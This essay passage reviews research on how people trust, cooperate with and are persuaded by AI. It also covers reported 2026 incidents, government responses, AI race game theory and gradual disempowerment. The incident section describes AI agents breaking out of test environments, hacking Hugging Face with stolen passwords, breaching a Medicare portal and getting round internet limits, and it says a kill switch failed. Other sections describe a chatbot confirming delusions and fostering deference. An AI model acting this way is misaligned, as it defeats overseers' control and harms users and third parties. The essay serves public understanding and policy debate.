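The difference among the Japanese players was small enough to be chance. Americans who took advantage of the AI reported hardly any guilt, averaging 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, while the Japanese who did so averaged 2.5. The Americans were not acting in self-defence, because they made their choice after the AI had already trusted them. Before the game, 83 per cent of the American second players had predicted that it would.

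The AI in these games was no more capable than the people. It cooperated exactly as often as human players had, and the researchers told participants that its developers wanted it to weigh outcomes as people do. Each pair also played only once, so the AI could not retaliate, and anyone who betrayed it came out ahead.

*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 1,152 people. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Participants played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages before choosing. When they knew their partner was an AI, they cooperated less with an AI that always cooperated than with other people. They cooperated about as much with a "fair" AI as with people. The fair AI considered both sides' interests, put its own slightly first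 and occasionally broke a promise. Participants broke their promises to every kind of AI more often than their promises to people.

Cheating a partner who will be back next round can lose a player more than it gains. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play repeated games, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In each round, players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both cheated. If only one cheated, that player earned 37 and the other got nothing. Games lasted five rounds on average. As in Proto and colleagues' experiments, a player whose partner stopped cooperating once cheated therefore earned more by cooperating throughout than by cheating, 150 points compared with 105.

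Even so, people cooperated in only 49 per cent of rounds when they could not communicate with the AI. A single chat before the game raised this to 84 per cent, and chatting before every round added almost nothing. With chat, people cooperated at least as much with the AI as with another human. When cooperation broke down, the human had almost always cheated first.

This is encouraging for the kind of trade Salib and Goldstein hope for between people and AIs, since both sides do well if they talk first and expect to meet again. But some participants may have been too trusting. About 40 per cent of those who could chat every round played as if they would cooperate whatever the AI did, compared with 15 per cent of those with a human partner. Someone who really plays that way earns nothing if the partner starts cheating. GPT-5.2 rarely cheated, so these participants had no reason to regret their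 trust. The prisoner's dilemma also leaves a more capable player little room to use its abilities, so we can learn more from these experiments about how people treat machines than about how they treat machines more capable than themselves.

### Being persuaded

AI is better than people at arguing by text. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of what makes AI persuasive, assigned 76,977 British adults to conversations with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement out of 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

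The most persuasive method was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence. A model told to do this moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point. Extra training for persuasion could make a small model as convincing as a much larger one. But methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the original shift in their opinions remained.

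Unlike that study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled humans, in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinions, compared with a non-political chat.

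| Persuader | Points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

In two four-hour coaching sessions, 43 of the debaters tried to learn from the winning AI. They practised against it and could see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. But when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. Normally it wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. Its advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote, much as the population of AIs that Holden Karnofsky imagines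 would win through its numbers.

Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI, let alone that it was the better persuader. Being told might not have helped much, since earlier research found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Suspecting the AI's motives may protect people better. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of economic misconceptions if they thought it was politically biased.

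Whether persuasion leaves people better off depends on whether what they come to believe is true. Participants were poor judges of this. Whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate. Thomas Costello and colleagues have shown that chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories (2024) and into them (2026).

The AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers did. In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had talked about something else, those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more, and those who had talked to a professional fundraiser gave 7 pence more.

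When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. One conversation therefore does little lasting harm or good, but an AI that talked to someone every day could keep trying to persuade them.

### Accepting the machine's answer

People can also let an AI think for them even when it isn't trying to persuade them. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this "cognitive surrender". In three experiments, they gave 1,372 people puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p.

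In the first experiment, some of the 359 participants could consult a chatbot, which gave the right answer to some puzzles and a confident wrong answer to others. Those with access consulted it about half the time. When they did, they followed its answer 93 per cent of the time when it was right and 80 per cent when it was wrong. People without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0 per cent when its answer was right and 31.5 per cent when its answer was wrong. People with the chatbot were also more confident, although it was wrong about half the time.

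This sounds like a disaster, but the chatbot helped people overall. Let p be the share of puzzles on which it is right. If people go on using it in the same way, they break even when:

71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) = 45.8

p ≈ 0.36

A chatbot that was right more than 36 per cent of the time would therefore leave them better off on average. Deferring to an AI may be rational in tasks where it is more accurate than people, as Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) acknowledges, but it is difficult to know which tasks those are.

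People are not very good at working out for themselves whether an AI is reliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. The AI argued always for the right answer, always for the wrong one, or for each half the time, but nobody told participants this. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a reliable AI persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and an unreliable one 21 per cent. When they did not, the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, and the one that was always right 38 per cent.

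Jones and colleagues also found that trust in the AI started high and fell only when participants saw it make mistakes. In another of their experiments, AI advisers persuaded people 83 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for human advisers. People therefore seem to assume that an AI knows more than they do until they learn otherwise. This assumption works reasonably well when people soon find out whether the AI was right, but badly when a decision takes ten years to show results or cannot be reversed. Such decisions would matter most in dealing with a superintelligence.

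Having an AI to ask also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong. In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. In the second main experiment, access to AI cut correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

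Paying people for accuracy helped a little. When people won 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and were reminded of this before every question, those with AI declined 8 per cent of the questions instead of 2 per cent. Shaw and Nave likewise found that people rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers when they were paid for accuracy and told each result, but wrong answers still did harm. Someone who has found AI usually right has a fairly good reason to trust it on a new question, but the researchers in both studies had rigged the advice, so that trust hurt people's results.

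### Longer use and higher stakes

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour and had at most a few pounds at stake. The AI was better than people at only one thing, or had no advantage at all, and it had no plans of its own that depended on winning people's trust. The results could therefore overstate or understate how vulnerable people are to a smarter agent. People might be much more careful if their lives depended on the answer, and they could ask friends or experts for help. But a capable agent with months to persuade someone might influence them far more than a stranger could in a nine-minute chat.

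In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025, looking for ones that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over personal decisions. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic. The most common severe problem was Claude confirming delusions or making things up, which happened in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases.

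Milder cases were more common in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of this kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Some people sent romantic messages exactly as Claude had written them, and a few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. These users evidently thought that the AI knew better than they did.

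Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom reveals what someone did next. Well under one conversation in a thousand showed clear signs that the user had acted on false beliefs or against their own values, but many people who regret taking advice never tell the chatbot. More worryingly, users rated the riskier conversations higher than average. Companies often train AI systems on such ratings, so they could unintentionally train the systems to encourage deference.

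Deferring to a smarter agent can also erode the skills people would need to stop deferring. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. The doctors had good reason to use it, because such systems find more growths. But when they worked without it, they found growths in 22 per cent of patients, compared with 28 per cent before their centres introduced AI. The study was not a randomised experiment, and something else may have changed at the same time. If AI was the cause, a few months of using it led these doctors to miss growths in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found them.

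## How societies have responded so far

In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell imagines a superior alien civilisation emailing humanity: "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years." In TIME's retelling, the aliens get an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns.

To respond competently, people would at least have to notice the warning and believe it, agree in sufficient numbers on what to do, have some means of doing it, and finish before the aliens arrived. A superintelligence ought to be easier to deal with than aliens in one respect, because it will come only if people build it. That decision belongs mostly to a few companies and governments, so premise 6 depends more on how they behave than on how one person behaves with a chatbot.

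Governments have acted on a warning like this before. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which led to a near-total ban on the gases. But a few companies made most of the gases and could sell substitutes, and no country expected to dominate the world by producing more of the gases.

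### Chances to stop

Some people think that stopping a dangerous machine would be easy. Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, tamper-proof doomsday computer is "don't build one." In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI that was wiping them out and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he had become more worried, mainly about misuse.) Swoboda and colleagues turn remarks like these into the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument:

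1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. At these checkpoints people decide whether to build it, whether to give up control of the resources it needs, whether to automate the whole economy, whether to let it near weapons of mass destruction, and whether to shut it down.
3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

Therefore people can prevent the catastrophe by making good decisions.

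Blake Richards and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips. It would therefore want to preserve people, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. Until machines could do all the work themselves, people would have many chances to change their minds.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint would help much once a superintelligence exists. It could earn money on financial markets and break into weapons systems, and it might become so entangled with banks and power grids that switching it off would do enormous damage. They think a checkpoint before anyone builds it is more promising, but people would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance, which is hard because new AI models often have abilities their makers didn't predict. Everyone able to build it would also have to refuse. When the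 Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause in March 2023, no leading company joined.

These objections are most convincing when applied to a finished superintelligence, which is by definition very good at getting round obstacles. They are less convincing when applied to the weaker systems that will come first, because people can still switch those off and learn from each failure. But it doesn't follow that they will.

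### How quickly anyone noticed

The incidents of 2026 tested whether people would notice an AI system doing something it shouldn't. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an AI attack on its computers, and OpenAI did not reveal until days later that its own models were responsible, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Fortune (2026) identifies them as the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased research system. The models broke out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw, and got into Hugging Face partly with stolen passwords and keys.

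Hugging Face noticed the intruders itself, but some other victims did not. After the attack, Anthropic searched the records of more than 141,000 cybersecurity tests for similar cases. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that Anthropic found three, and that two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) explains that the models in these cases had not technically escaped, because somebody had connected them to the internet by mistake.

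Disclosure could take months. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On 25 September OpenAI also said it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites.

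By then OpenAI's own monitoring could work much faster. On 20 September an agent assigned to look up information got round the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, as 北京商报 also reports. But the company's kill switch failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

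The record is mixed, and it probably makes the people involved look better than they were, because it contains only the incidents that somebody eventually found. It does show that an off switch can fail. OpenAI seems to have repaired the one that failed, which was possible because the failure did little harm. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, a central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

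### What the incidents mean

People who acknowledge the same incidents can still disagree about what they mean. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports Yann LeCun's view that the recent cases mainly reflect bad engineering, not a threat to human existence. He is right that better isolation would have prevented several of them. But an incident can reveal both weak isolation and a capable AI system, and people who expect more capable systems will want to do more than improve the isolation.

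In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast to find the source of such disagreements. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into its premises, including unstated ones. The interviews contained 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers found that opposing sides disagreed mainly about what would happen next and what would cause it, and seldom about present facts.

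LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree on the current state of AI, and both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative AI systems, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects new defences to follow each new danger, as they have in the past. Yampolskiy, by contrast, thinks that keeping a superintelligence safe would require the most complex software ever written to have no faults for a hundred years or more, with no second chance after a mistake.

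Podcast guests are not a representative sample of decision-makers. But if Koçak and colleagues are right, more incidents may not bring agreement, because both sides can accept all the facts about an incident and still expect different things to happen in the future.

### Companies that stopped for a fortnight

No leading company would pause in 2023, but OpenAI paused twice in 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), first published on 18 August, describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It was worried by the Hugging Face attack and by early signs that Astra, a model it was developing, might be dangerously good at hacking. Among the new precautions, monitoring alone required extra computing equal to about 20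 per cent of that used by the activity being monitored.

OpenAI announced the second pause on 25 September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and reports that it expected to have to "hit pause" again. Training restarted on 1 October, and ChatGPT kept running throughout the pause. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and suspended some training it considered inessential.

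Pinker and Schmidt could fairly cite these pauses as evidence for their view, since a company noticed a danger and stopped, at real cost to itself. But neither pause lasted much more than two weeks, and the company that stood to lose money by stopping decided when it was safe to start again.

Many people inside AI companies would like somebody else to have the power to slow AI development. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading companies signed a letter asking for the "tools" to slow down, according to Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that they didn't want a pause yet but wanted to be able to pause later, with help from a third party. The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) reports that some companies have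 asked governments to regulate them so that AI does not become too capable for them to control. On 28 September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to document the safety of the most advanced training runs before continuing them.

Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, reports Russell's account of a private conversation with the head of an AI company, whom Russell would not name. The executive called the situation an arms race that no company could leave on its own and only governments could stop. The executive didn't expect governments to stop it unless a disaster like Chernobyl happened first.

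### What governments have agreed

In the United States, the public seems to want slower development. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (8 October 2026) found that 64 per cent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, described in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), 73 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But politicians know that people can worry about something without voting on it.

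The US government has relied mainly on voluntary promises. In September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House safety accord that has no formal means of enforcement. MeriTalk reports that in July a group of policy and research organisations asked for an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack, similar to a plane crash investigation.

Members of Congress have put forward stronger measures, but as of 4 December none was law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models:

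- *The FRONTIER Act* sets no binding federal safety standards.
- *The MONITOR Act* would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- *The SAFE AI Act*, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Requiring approval before release would not be enough by itself, because one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was still being tested and had not been released. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to addressing this, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. According to Constantin, Geoffrey Hinton said in October that people had only "a couple of years to adapt".

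International agreement has gone less far. On 13 October 2026, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and about 400 other scientists from 34 countries asked for a body to oversee containment standards for AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks, and to keep a register of serious incidents. They wanted companies to isolate such systems from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. Scientists had also proposed an international body in September 2024, according to Fortune (2024). It would have ensured that countries registered advanced models and set "tripwires", warning signs that would trigger action. A few days before the 2026 letter, the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the EU's existing AI law was enough to deal with rogue systems.

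The United States and China have started talking about AI. After a summit in September, the US announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios, 2026). In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again, in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

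On 30 November Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Governments have moved fairly quickly by the standards of diplomacy, since the Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first warning about ozone depletion. But almost everything they have done about the most advanced systems is still voluntary, under discussion or planned for next year.

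### Why they race when all would rather slow down

The head of an AI company who keeps racing while asking governments to stop the race may be sincere. To see why, suppose two countries can each race to build superintelligence or slow down. With invented numbers, winning the race is worth 100 and losing 0. If both slow down, they share the benefits and each gets 60. If the AI escapes human control, each gets −100.

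Suppose also that there is a 5 per cent chance of losing control if one country races, and a 10 per cent chance if both do, because each cuts corners to stay ahead. Two racing countries are equally likely to win. The expected results are:

- racing alone: (0.95 × 100) − (0.05 × 100) = 90
- slowing down while the other races: (0.95 × 0) − (0.05 × 100) = −5
- both racing: (0.90 × 50) − (0.10 × 100) = 35

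| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 60 each | A −5, B 90 |
| **A races** | A 90, B −5 | 35 each |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both sides race and expect a payoff of 35, although both would have preferred 60. Their rivalry has also doubled the chance that the machine escapes everyone's control. In this case, people who expect humans to remain the real danger and people who fear the machine are both partly right, because each danger makes the other larger.

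*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists two further dangers of a race between the United States and China. The country that starts it may lose, and the race may lead to war, for instance if one government fears that the other is about to gain a decisive advantage. The paper also quotes a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. In the model, racing remains the better choice until the risk from one country racing reaches 20 per cent.

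Enough fear of disaster changes the result. The next table keeps the same values but raises the probability that both countries assign to disaster if one of them races. As before, that probability doubles if both race.

| Chance of disaster if one races | Race alone | Both slow down | Slow down while the other races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 60 | −5 | 35 |
| 22% | 56 | 60 | −22 | −16 |
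| 30% | 40 | 60 | −30 | −40 |

At 22 per cent, each country prefers to slow down if it expects its rival to slow down, but to race if it expects its rival to race, so that it isn't left behind. At 30 per cent, slowing down is better whatever the rival does, so the race ends without a treaty.

But both countries have to be afraid for both to slow down. If country A puts the chance of disaster at 30 per cent and country B puts it at 5 per cent, A slows down while B races. Disagreement between experts is therefore dangerous, because each government can listen to the experts who suit it. Public mood also differs between countries. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous.

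In the middle case, a country could start a race just by wrongly believing that its rival had already started. Rendall and colleagues think this could happen. They see little sign, at least in public, that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and note that much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies with a stake in it. If American leaders act on that talk, China may feel it has to race too.

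Others have argued for racing. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to make its AI safe. That makes sense if the leader would slow down at the critical moment and its rival would wait. Rendall and colleagues doubt both. They think the present US government has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would have the right goals, and that a rival that expected to lose might attack first.

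### What inspection could change

Countries that don't trust each other can still keep an agreement if each can see what the other is doing. In the first version of the model, suppose that inspectors would catch a country that raced in secret with probability q, early enough for the other to start racing too. The cheat would then get 35 instead of 90. Keeping the agreement is better when:

35q + 90(1 − q) < 60

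q > 0.55

Inspectors do not have to be perfect, because cheating is not worthwhile if they would catch it more than about 55 per cent of the time.

Arms control treaties seem to have worked better when they allowed inspections. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, but the treaty had no system of inspection, and the Soviet government secretly expanded its programme. The 1987 treaty on medium-range nuclear missiles let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other, and by 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

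AI is harder to inspect because satellites can't see software, though the large data centres that train the most advanced systems are easier to find. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances while leaving people free to use today's safer systems. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. This might work for some years, but Rendall and colleagues warn that better methods will eventually let people build a superintelligence with ordinary hardware. Governments might also refuse to let foreign inspectors into data centres that do secret military work. Advanced AI could help with the monitoring, but each side would have to trust it.

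Some kinds of openness could increase the danger. In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several AI teams that could go faster by taking fewer precautions. The danger increased as the teams learned more about each other's abilities, because a team that knows its rival is close behind has a stronger reason to skip precautions. Inspectors would therefore do more good by confirming that a country had stopped AI development than by revealing its progress.

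Extra teams can also add to the danger. A 2020 survey found 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed at artificial general intelligence, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Very few could now afford to compete with the leading companies. But if a superintelligence became cheap to build, the least cautious team could decide for everyone whether to build one. Rendall and colleagues therefore think shared safety research is worth pursuing even if limits on AI prove impossible, because whoever built a superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to control it.

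### Losing influence a little at a time

People could also lose their say gradually, without an AI race, an AI escaping control or a single dramatic decision. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to keep them running. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI took over most of these roles, people would lose much of their power to make institutions serve them.

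The process might go like this:

1. A company replaces most of its staff with AI because the AI is cheaper, and its competitors have to follow or go bankrupt.
2. Wages shrink as a share of the economy. In rich countries, roughly half of all tax revenue comes from personal income tax and social security contributions, so governments come to depend more on taxing AI companies.
3. Politicians pay more attention to those companies and less to voters, who have lost the power to strike.
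4. AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, and influence what they want from politicians in the first place.

Each change makes the others harder to reverse. This can happen without any AI wanting power or deceiving anyone, even if everyone involved acts sensibly. That is a problem for the checkpoints argument, which treats full automation of the economy as a moment when people could stop and reconsider, because there may be no such moment if jobs are automated one at a time.

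Oil-rich countries offer some evidence of what happens when a government depends less on its citizens' work. Governments that get most of their money from oil have tended to be less democratic. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found its oil in 1969. That suggests people could keep their influence if they secured it before the government's money started coming from elsewhere. But Norwegians still staff Norway's government, police and army, and a fully automated country would not need people for those jobs.

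People have automated most of their work before. Two centuries ago, most people in the world farmed. Few people in rich countries do so now, and people there have far more political influence than their ancestors had. But when machines replaced farmworkers, factories and offices still needed people. An AI that could do nearly every job could do most of the new ones too.

Retired people are a better counterexample. They do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. Their influence comes from their votes and savings rather than their usefulness to employers, and in principle everyone could have votes and savings in an automated economy. But it also helps pensioners that the people who would have to carry out any plan to take away their votes have parents and expect to grow old.

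The most hopeful reply is that AI could help people keep control. If everyone had a loyal adviser much more intelligent than any politician, it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on people failing to notice. Every company's adviser might warn it that full automation would be bad for humanity, but also that it would go bankrupt if it alone held back. This is the same problem as the race between two countries, but with millions of players. The advisers might solve it by negotiating an agreement and checking that everyone kept it, but people would then be relying on AI for that as well.

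People have begun to rely on AI to guard against AI. OpenAI's plan of 18 August uses automated investigators to watch its models, and the company expects AI to "soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". This is probably sensible, because no human staff could read everything that thousands of agents do. But if the investigators and the models they watch shared a weakness, as copies of a Go program do, the victims of an escape might be the ones to report it, as they were in July.
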